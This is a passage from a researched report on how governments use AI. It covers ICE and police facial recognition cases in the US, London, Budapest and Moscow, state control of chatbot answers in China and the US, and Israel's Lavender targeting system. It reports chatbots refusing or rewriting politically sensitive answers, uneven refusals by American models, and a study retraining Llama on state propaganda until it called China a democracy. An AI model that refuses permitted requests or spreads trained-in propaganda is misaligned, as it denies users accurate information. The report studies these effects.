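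Other efforts have achieved less. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in early 2026 to bar ICE and CBP from using facial recognition, but the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) judged in June that bills and open letters had made no meaningful difference. In February 2026, the DHS inspector general opened an audit of how the department handles biometric data, though inspectors general can only recommend changes. Illinois passed two laws to restrain immigration agents, and the federal government sued to overturn them. A judge has allowed the suit to proceed, according to Law&Crime.

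Current and former Palantir employees have objected to the company's work for ICE, but it has still taken on another immigration contract, this time with the agency that handles visas and citizenship (Fortune, 2025). A supplier's refusal can matter more than employees' objections, as it did when Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, but Palantir's management supports what ICE is doing.

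### What the objections changed

The clearest reversal of a mass automated decision involved foreign students. In spring 2025 ICE ran about 1.3 million students' names through a police database and cancelled the records of thousands who had matches, some for minor or dismissed charges, which put their right to stay in doubt. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, judges ruled for many of them, and within weeks ICE restored the records nationwide. The matching was too simple to count as AI, but the case shows that courts can undo such a decision quickly if each person affected knows about it and can find a lawyer.

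In Oregon, Judge Kasubhai barred warrantless arrests unless the agent first decides that the particular person is likely to escape. ICE must also report on these arrests every thirty days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order covers only Oregon, and the government appealed in April 2026. Judges in Colorado and Washington, D.C. have imposed similar limits. These rulings restrict arrests but leave agents free to use ELITE and Mobile Fortify.

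The Medicaid case shows that limits on data are hard to enforce. Officials broke Chhabria's order within weeks by sending ICE a file on millions of people, including legal residents, and ICE passed it to Palantir, as Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports. Chhabria paused the sharing in May. In July the government admitted that health officials had sent the same file again by mistake. ICE said it had deleted the file without using it for enforcement, then found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. As proof that Palantir had deleted its copy, the states received a redacted chat in which ICE staff appeared to ask the company to delete it. By September the judge was telling both sides to agree on the scope of his order, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

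After the Boston trial, Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the government had unconstitutionally targeted non-citizens for their political views. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the academic associations that had sued.

At the start of December 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the most direct challenge to Mobile Fortify, a lawsuit in which Illinois and Chicago had asked the court to stop the face scans along with other tactics. She found that they had filed too late and had not shown that they had the right to sue. They have until 1 February to try again, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). Ellis added that she did not condone the administration's conduct.

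A lawsuit against a local police detective may offer a way to challenge arrests based on face recognition. Police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on cheque fraud charges in 2024 after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not bind ICE, whose agents can usually cite an additional reason for an arrest, such as a number plate or a name on a list.

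## Live facial recognition in London, Budapest and Moscow

Live facial recognition scans crowds, whereas ICE agents usually scan one face at a time. Cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist in real time, so police can check thousands of people in an afternoon without stopping them. London's police do this on busy streets, and Moscow's do it in the metro. In Hungary, a 2025 law let police use facial recognition on people who attended a banned Pride march. The software does much the same job in each place, so most of the differences in how people fared come from the governments that used it.

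### From a face to an alert

According to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a ruling on London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), and CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), a law firm's commentary on it, a live match goes like this:

1. Police draw up a watchlist of people they are looking for. The software turns each person's photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.
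2. Cameras film a street, and the software makes a template of each face that passes.
3. The software compares that template with every template on the watchlist and scores how similar they are.
4. If a score reaches a set level, the similarity threshold, officers receive an alert. Otherwise the system deletes the passer-by's template immediately.
5. An officer compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person.

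The police choose the threshold. A higher one produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people on the list.

Even a low false alert rate can produce many false alerts, because people on the list are rare. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past the cameras, that 50 of them are on the watchlist, and that the software recognises 45 of the 50. Suppose also that it wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other people, a false alert rate of 0.1%. There are 99,950 of them, so it flags about 100 by mistake. Officers then receive 145 alerts, and 69% of these point to the wrong person. In general, if N people pass, W of them are on the watchlist, the software recognises a share h of those W, and it wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then:

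share of alerts that are wrong = f(N − W) / (f(N − W) + hW)

The Met does far better than this. In the year to September 2025 it counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of about 0.0003%, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). At that rate the imaginary crowd would produce a false alert only about one time in three, but a metro with six million journeys a day would produce about 20 a day, or more than 7,000 a year. The software compares each face with every entry on the watchlist, so a list ten times as long produces roughly ten times as many false alerts.

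### London: what the cameras find

The Met first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in routine policing since 2020. In 2025 it scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the cameras, puts the number of faces scanned at 4.2 million. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, reported 12 false alerts for the year in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

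According to the force's last annual report, 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 produced 2,077 alerts, which led to 962 arrests (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). More than a quarter of the arrests related to violence against women and girls. Officers arrested none of the 10 people wrongly flagged. They let four walk on and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

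Nearly half of the alerts ended in an arrest, which is a good rate for a police tool. The rate per person scanned is much lower, at about three arrests for every 10,000 faces, and it depends on where the cameras are. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests.

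Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged in the Met's report were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant". That is hard to accept, because about one in seven Londoners is black, and even if half of the people who passed the cameras had been black, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people by chance only about once in 18 times. Biased software is one possible cause. Another is the watchlist, because the software more easily confuses two people of the same ethnicity, so a list with many black faces will produce more false alerts for black passers-by.

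### London: what the courts changed

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the first major case after South Wales Police scanned him twice. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in 2020, in Bridges v South Wales Police. The judges found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also found the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. They did not object to the technology itself, so forces could keep using it once they had written tighter rules.

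Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, were the next to sue, in May 2024. That February, the Met's cameras near London Bridge had matched Thompson with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

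The threat of a ruling achieved more than the ruling itself. According to the claimants, the Met reviewed its policy after the case began, accepted that parts of it were unclear, and paid Thompson a settlement. They say that in September 2024 it stopped adding people to watchlists merely because they were victims, at "risk of harm", or associates of someone else on the list. The High Court confirms that the Met adopted a new policy in September 2024 after a review.

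In April 2026 the court dismissed the challenge to that new policy. The Met may now use live facial recognition at crime hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and weigh its effect on rights, including the risk that it will discourage lawful protest. The judges decided that these rules limit officers' discretion clearly enough. Big Brother Watch says the Met defines crime hotspots so broadly that it could put cameras in most of the city, and is raising money for an appeal.

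The judges did not decide whether live facial recognition was unlawful in principle, whether it was disproportionate, or whether the Met had neglected its duty to consider equality, because Thompson and Carlo did not argue those points. Outsiders will also struggle to check how the police apply the policy. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study the use of AI in policing, point out that the police find few of the people on their watchlists, and that the lists are hard to audit because the police delete them.

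### London: the missing statute

Parliament has never passed a law specifically about police use of facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, data protection law, human rights law and their own policies, which the Home Office concedes is a patchwork in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Lord Foster, chair of the House of Lords' justice committee, asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why legislation was "all taking so long". He also asked why she had allowed police to move from vans to fixed cameras without a proper legal basis. Mahmood replied that a legal basis already existed but that the 43 forces needed consistent rules.

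The government published its plan on 4 November 2026. A new law would let police use facial recognition only when they have reason to think that wanted people could be in an area. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The bill is not yet before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said it does not yet explain how police would measure necessity and proportionality, or whether the watchdog would have enough money.

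The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. It cites a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Met reported that crime there fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a figure for similar areas that had no cameras, it is unclear how much of that fall the cameras caused.

### Budapest: a march against the cameras

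Hungary's parliament voted 136 to 27 in March 2025 to ban Pride events and to let the authorities identify participants with facial recognition, according to the Washington Blade's *New Hungarian law bans Pride marches*. In April, parliament amended the constitution along the same lines. Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance* puts the maximum fine for attending at 550 euros, and Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary* (2026) says organisers faced up to a year in prison. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government said the ban protected children.

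Hungary's 2025 law let police use facial recognition to identify people who had committed no offence more serious than joining a march. Police did not need live cameras for this, because they can photograph a crowd and have a state institute compare the faces with the pictures citizens supplied for identity cards, passports and driving licences. London's watchlist contains people the police are looking for, whereas Hungary's was, in effect, almost the whole adult population.

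Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the 2025 Pride march a city event, but the police banned it anyway. It went ahead on 28 June and was the largest Pride march in Hungary's history. The organisers estimated that more than 350,000 people attended, according to PBS's *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride*, though other estimates are closer to 100,000 or 200,000. In July the police said they would not punish people for attending. Facial recognition can deter people from joining a march of a few hundred, because the police can follow up every match. The police could have used it to identify many of the marchers in Budapest, but the government would then have had to fine at least 100,000 people less than a year before an election.

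Voters removed Orbán in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026). Police allowed the march that June, and tens of thousands of people came, according to DW (2026). But the new government had not repealed the 2025 ban by then, so the marchers depended on the police choosing not to enforce it. In April the EU's top court had struck down a different Hungarian law, passed in 2021, that restricted what people could say about homosexuality.

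### What the EU AI Act allows

Hungary already had a legal limit on live facial recognition when it passed the ban. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has since February 2025 prohibited police from identifying people by their faces in public places in real time. It makes three exceptions:

- searches for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
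- the prevention of a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- searches for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even in these cases, a country must first pass a law that permits the use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may begin first and apply for approval within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, and no authority may make a decision that harms someone based solely on a software match. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for national security.

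Attending a march falls under none of the Act's exceptions, so scanning the crowd in Budapest live would have been illegal. It is less clear whether Hungary's method of comparing photographs was. The Act counts a search as real-time even after a short delay, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not say how short the delay must be. Its looser rules for later searches of recorded images, which usually require approval within 48 hours and a link to a crime, did not yet apply in June 2025, and its penalties took effect only that August. Rights groups urged the EU to act against Orbán's government, but Hungarians defeated the ban themselves by ignoring it and later by voting.

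Britain is outside the EU, but in its submission *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the civil liberties group Liberty asks the government to take the Act as its model. That would change London's practice a good deal, because the Met's watchlists include people it only wants to check, such as sex offenders under court orders, and senior police officers rather than judges approve each deployment.

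### Moscow: from protesters to conscripts

Moscow had equipped more than 3,000 street cameras with live facial recognition by September 2017, and it extended the system to the metro in spring 2018. Biometric Update's *Russia uses its facial recognition system to show reporters who's the boss* gives a later estimate of 180,000 cameras that collect faces. During the COVID-19 pandemic the authorities used the cameras to fine people who broke lockdown. In 2021 police used them to find people who had protested against the imprisonment of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, sometimes weeks later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Digital Gulag*. By August 2023 activists had counted at least 595 cases in which the authorities used the system against dissenters. In 141 of these, police detained people preventively.

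The best documented case is Nikolay Glukhin's. In 2019 he travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police found pictures of his protest on the messaging service Telegram during routine monitoring. Glukhin said they used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures, collected station camera footage of his journey, and several days later used live recognition to find and arrest him in the metro. A Russian court convicted him of failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

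Glukhin could not prove how the police had found him, because Russian law does not require them to record their use of facial recognition or to tell the person concerned. The judges in Strasbourg inferred that the police had used it, because they saw no other explanation for how quickly he was identified and the Russian government had never plainly denied it. They held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and that states using facial recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the judgment leaves room for states with such safeguards to use the technology.

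British judges apply the European Convention on Human Rights, and the High Court tested the Met's policy against it in Thompson's case. Russia had left the convention by the time the Strasbourg court ruled in Glukhin, and had not communicated with the court since March 2022. The ruling did not stop Moscow's police from using facial recognition.

After Russia began drafting men for the war in Ukraine in September 2022, police also used facial recognition in the Moscow metro to catch those who had not reported. The watchlist included people whom police knew only from protests. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) describes Yulia Zhivtsova, an activist whom the system flagged as a draftee by mistake. She said it had used a photograph police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. Police released her, but charged her with "discrediting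 the Russian army" because she had the words "no to war" tattooed on her palm.

In April 2023 Moscow's chief enlistment officer, Maxim Loktev, confirmed that the city was using its cameras to look for conscripts, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). He said many men did not live at their registered addresses, so officials could not hand them a summons. Human rights lawyers also accuse the police of unlawful detentions. Timofey Vaskin, of a group that advises conscripts, said in 2025 that these had become a massive problem, especially in the metro, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) reports.

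A young bank worker told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by the Kyiv Post, that he had avoided the metro for weeks before heavy traffic forced him to take it one evening in late 2024. Two officers detained him at the next station, and within three days he was in a military unit. Conscripts officially do not fight in Ukraine, but lawyers say officers press them to sign contracts that send them there. A man in Moscow can therefore lose far more than 20 minutes because of a wrong alert, or a correct one that a court might have set aside.

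### Lawsuits and watchlists

Men in Russia can appeal against their call-up. But according to Oleg Filatchev, who heads the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia, enlistment offices then mark them in government databases as if they were draft dodgers, and the cameras pick them out. The Moscow Times' *Moscow using facial recognition to detain men challenging military drafts* (2025) describes how police detained his 19-year-old client in the metro in October 2025 and took him to a conscription centre. Filatchev said about 20 other young men were there in similar circumstances. If he is right, going to court can get a person added to a watchlist in Moscow, unlike in London, where a lawsuit led to categories of people being removed. This is one group's account, though it fits what Vaskin and the bank worker described.

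The Met publishes its false alerts, but the public learns of Moscow's only when someone like Zhivtsova finds a lawyer or a journalist. Moscow's police also use the cameras against ordinary criminals, and outsiders cannot tell what share of the stops is political. A full count might make the system look more like routine policing, or reveal many more wrongful detentions. Either way, the Strasbourg court established from Glukhin's case, and from public reports of many others, that officials used the system to find peaceful protesters.

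London's safeguards are real, but the Met wrote the policy that limits who may go on a watchlist and could rewrite it, subject to another court challenge. A legislature can also widen such a list quickly, as Hungary's did when one vote added marchers to the people police could look for, without any new cameras. The EU already prohibits live scanning of that kind, and Britain's bill would be the country's first statute to limit it. Hungary's new government has the votes to repeal the march ban and the accompanying search power, but it left both in place in its first months.

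## State control of what chatbots say in China and the United States

Some advocates of racing expect AI models to spread the winner's values to users around the world. Researchers can test this more directly than most claims about the race by asking a Chinese and an American chatbot the same question and comparing the answers. China's government has regulated chatbots' answers since 2023. The US government has no such rules for chatbots offered to the public, but since 2025 it has attached political conditions to the models it buys.

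### Approval before release in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed 2026 study by Pan and Xu, quotes the main provisions. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires any service that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party body that controls the internet, before the public can use it. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

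To register, a company gives the CAC its rules for vetting training data, its list of test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, as Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, explain. They work for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for their report. CAC staff reportedly then test the model themselves. The CAC does not publish its pass mark, but a national standard from 2025 gives a good idea of what it wants. According to Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, companies should:

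- discard any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable"
- check at least 4,000 items by hand from each body of training data, and find that at least 96% of them comply
- keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random 1,000
- make the model refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but fewer than 5% of those it should answer

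The limit on unnecessary refusals suggests that Beijing wants chatbots to be useful as well as compliant. The 31 risks include terrorism, obscenity and breaches of privacy, which governments elsewhere also worry about. But a companion set of test questions, which a Fudan University laboratory and a state standards institute released in 2024, treats "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. Colville and colleagues found only one sample question about biological weapons, and it concerned people who accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them.

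### Refusals and rewritten answers

Developers can control a model's answers by filtering its training data, by having people rate its answers so that it learns which ones to avoid, or by screening questions and answers while the model runs. Ryan and colleagues separated the effects of training from those of screening by running the same models on different companies' servers. They showed the models 160 pictures of sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, plus control pictures, and asked them to describe and explain each one.

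Alibaba's Qwen model answered fewer than 30% of requests about sensitive pictures when used through the company's own cloud service. Most of the others produced error messages about "inappropriate content". On an American company's servers, the same model answered 98% of requests in English, 80% of those in the simplified Chinese script used in mainland China and 65% of those in the traditional script used in Taiwan. Alibaba's filter therefore caused most of the refusals, and the model's training caused the rest. The filter also blocked some photographs of protests unrelated to China, including Black Lives Matter marches.

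Rewritten answers are harder for users to detect than refusals. Pan and Xu found that these answers may dispute the question, leave out the main facts or include made-up ones. When they asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

DeepSeek's answers became less open over several versions. China Media Project (2025) found that its V3 model fully answered 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 30% for the first version of R1, released in January 2025. The next version of R1 relied more on short stock answers that read like official statements. Government offices had begun adopting DeepSeek's models in the meantime, which may have made the company more careful.

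### How large the gap is

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and asked each model every question 100 times. They took the questions from protests censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while no American model refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

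Pan and Xu also tested other explanations. Asking in English made much less difference than the model's country of origin, so censored Chinese text in the training data probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The gap also shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models were not simply worse. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least among the Chinese models. Pan and Xu warn that this does not prove that the rules caused the refusals, and three of their four Chinese models date from 2023. Even so, regulation is the most plausible main cause.

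The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones for propaganda using 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Over the whole test, the DeepSeek models repeated such narratives four times as often as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI had a political audience, as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to announce that "American AI dominates", but its findings agree with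 those of academics.

Results depend heavily on which questions are asked. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five Chinese chatbots gave inaccurate answers 60% of the time, in both English and Mandarin. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked only about ten false claims that Beijing promotes. It also counted the statement that Taiwan is part of China as a failure, although that is a disputed political claim and not a simple factual error. NewsGuard tested ten Western models on two of the ten claims, and The Decoder reports that only Meta's Llama repeated one.

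Foreign users may see much less of this than Chinese ones. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the Chinese model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek evaluation, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### Monitoring minority languages

China plans to monitor what people write in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, but it needs special models to do so because commercial ones, including DeepSeek's, handle these languages poorly. Each language has relatively few speakers in China, so companies see little profit in them. Ryan and colleagues report that the education ministry stepped in, setting up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023 to build models in all four languages. The laboratory's researchers collect posts, pictures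 and videos and analyse the opinions in them. They aim to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that gives officials early warning of sensitive topics.

The laboratory also collects material from countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, so its work could affect Uyghurs and Tibetans who have left China. The laboratory's website and the state's procurement notices are better evidence of what officials want than of how well the software works. Companies still advertise for censors who read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that the software cannot yet replace them. If the software improves, police in Xinjiang could search the content of conversations as easily as they once searched phone records.

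### The American order on federal purchases

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means they should put accuracy first and admit uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality", which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

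The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. They must write the two principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. Vendors must supply their usage policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests or for details of changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. They may cancel the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance is not binding for national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

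A purchasing condition is much weaker than a licence to operate. A Chinese company that fails the CAC's review cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public. An American company that rejects Trump's conditions loses federal customers but can sell the same model to everyone else. It can also meet the conditions by building a special version for the government, and even in that version no topic is off limits. The conditions could still affect ordinary users if a company found it cheaper to train one model for everybody, or feared the administration would punish it in other ways. Officials also decide what counts as neutral, a power any administration could abuse.

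It is unclear whether the order has changed how any model behaves. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026), which passes the guidance on to contracting staff, dates only from May. Hickok (2026) also criticises the guidance because it lets vendors evaluate their own models and barely scrutinises existing contracts, so an agency might not notice a biased model. Anthropic has reported a score of 94% for political even-handedness, but it designed the test itself and had commercial reasons to want a good score even without the order.

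### The leanings of American models

Trump's complaint has some basis. Researchers who give chatbots political questionnaires have usually placed American models left of centre, but the size of this lean is hard to establish because the answers change with the wording of the questions.

*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) summarises better evidence on how American models treat foreign governments. The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer ones. These averages include DeepSeek as well as American companies' models.

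Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced every protest flyer the researchers requested against Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no political request about any country. American companies' choices, made without government orders, thus greatly affected what users could get.

American models also absorb Chinese propaganda from their training data. A study in Nature, which Osmonbekov also describes, compared American models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Judges rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China's leaders and institutions between 69% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% would mean no difference. These figures show how often the Chinese answer was more favorable, not by how much.

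*Model Audit*, a website that extends the study to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found the same tilt in every commercial model. A user who asks in Chinese is therefore likely to get a friendlier account of the Chinese government from any company's model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the most favourable to China in both languages, and even in English it described the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy".

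### What reaches users abroad

A foreigner who uses a Chinese company's app is subject to that company's filters. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a model, run it elsewhere and retrain it. This has made the models popular. Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the modified models posted on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues.

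Downloading a model removes the company's filter but keeps the effects of its training. Colville and colleagues found that downloading Kimi K2 Thinking could make its answers worse. The online version could search the web and gave balanced answers on religious freedom, although it cut off some answers about Xinjiang halfway. The downloaded version could not search and followed the Chinese government's line on both topics.

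Retraining helps, as Perplexity's altered version of DeepSeek R1 showed, but developers often do it incompletely. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found official Chinese framing in all of them. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant, had built its model on Qwen. When asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, the model answered in Chinese that it was inclined to support Beijing's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims based on DeepSeek, gave balanced information about Taiwan's history until the researchers added a stray apostrophe to the question, after which it answered that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

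The researchers asked each question only three times, which is too few to give a good estimate of how often this happens. They attribute the problem to the cost of retraining and to developers testing only notorious subjects such as Tiananmen. A company that knows what to look for and can afford the retraining should do better.

Other governments can also benefit from retraining. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen. In English, the model gave the facts about Emirati abuses in Yemeni prisons, but in Arabic it called them unreliable. American models can be retrained to favor Beijing too. The Nature researchers retrained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as a democracy.

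## Military targeting with AI by Israel, Russia, the United States and China

Armies use AI mainly against people in other countries, who cannot vote out the government that targets them and seldom get a hearing in its courts. The lawsuits that restrained ICE and London's police therefore have few military counterparts. Armies can still be compared by how they have used AI, the rules they set for themselves, and their governments' positions at the United Nations.

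A targeting support system is software that proposes military targets for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, but the best documented uses of AI in recent wars involve targeting support.

### How Lavender and the Gospel chose targets

In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, argued for a machine that could turn huge amounts of data into thousands of potential targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024) that the Israeli army had used such a system in Gaza after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. His investigation, for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served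 in the war.

Lavender flagged people, while a separate system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) flagged buildings that militants might be using. According to the officers, Lavender worked like this:

1. Engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.
2. The software looked for similar patterns in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise the score.
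3. Commanders set a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets.
4. An officer reviewed each name, often for about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man.
5. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the man's movements and alerted the army when he entered his family's home.
6. Officers estimated how many civilians were in the building and chose a bomb.

At its peak, Lavender's list held about 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had some link to a militant group. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or had his old phone. At 20 seconds a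 name, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The number of names depended on the cut-off. One officer told Abraham that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. A lower cut-off would have added people with weaker ties to the group, so the 90% figure may not have held for later lists.

The Gospel, Israel's targeting software, sped up the older practice of bombing buildings. According to The Conversation, a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the software produced 100 in a day.

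### How many civilian deaths the army allowed

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. Previously it had accepted no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking fighters. When the target was a battalion or brigade commander, it several times approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

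A limit on civilian deaths per strike does little to limit total deaths. If the Israeli army had attacked all 37,000 people on the list and killed 15 civilians each time, it would have killed 555,000 civilians, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. The actual toll was far lower because the army attacked fewer people and often killed fewer civilians per strike than it allowed. The software made the per-strike limit much more dangerous because officers no longer ran out of names to target.

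People set these limits, which explain more of the killing than Lavender's error rate does. Even if Lavender had identified every target correctly, the army would still have bombed homes where it expected to kill a dozen or more relatives and neighbours. The arrest quotas in Xinjiang had a similar effect on how police used their software.

### The Israeli military's reply and later inquiries

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that every target was lawful. It also said it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm. Fortune (2024) noted that outsiders could not verify what Abraham's sources said.

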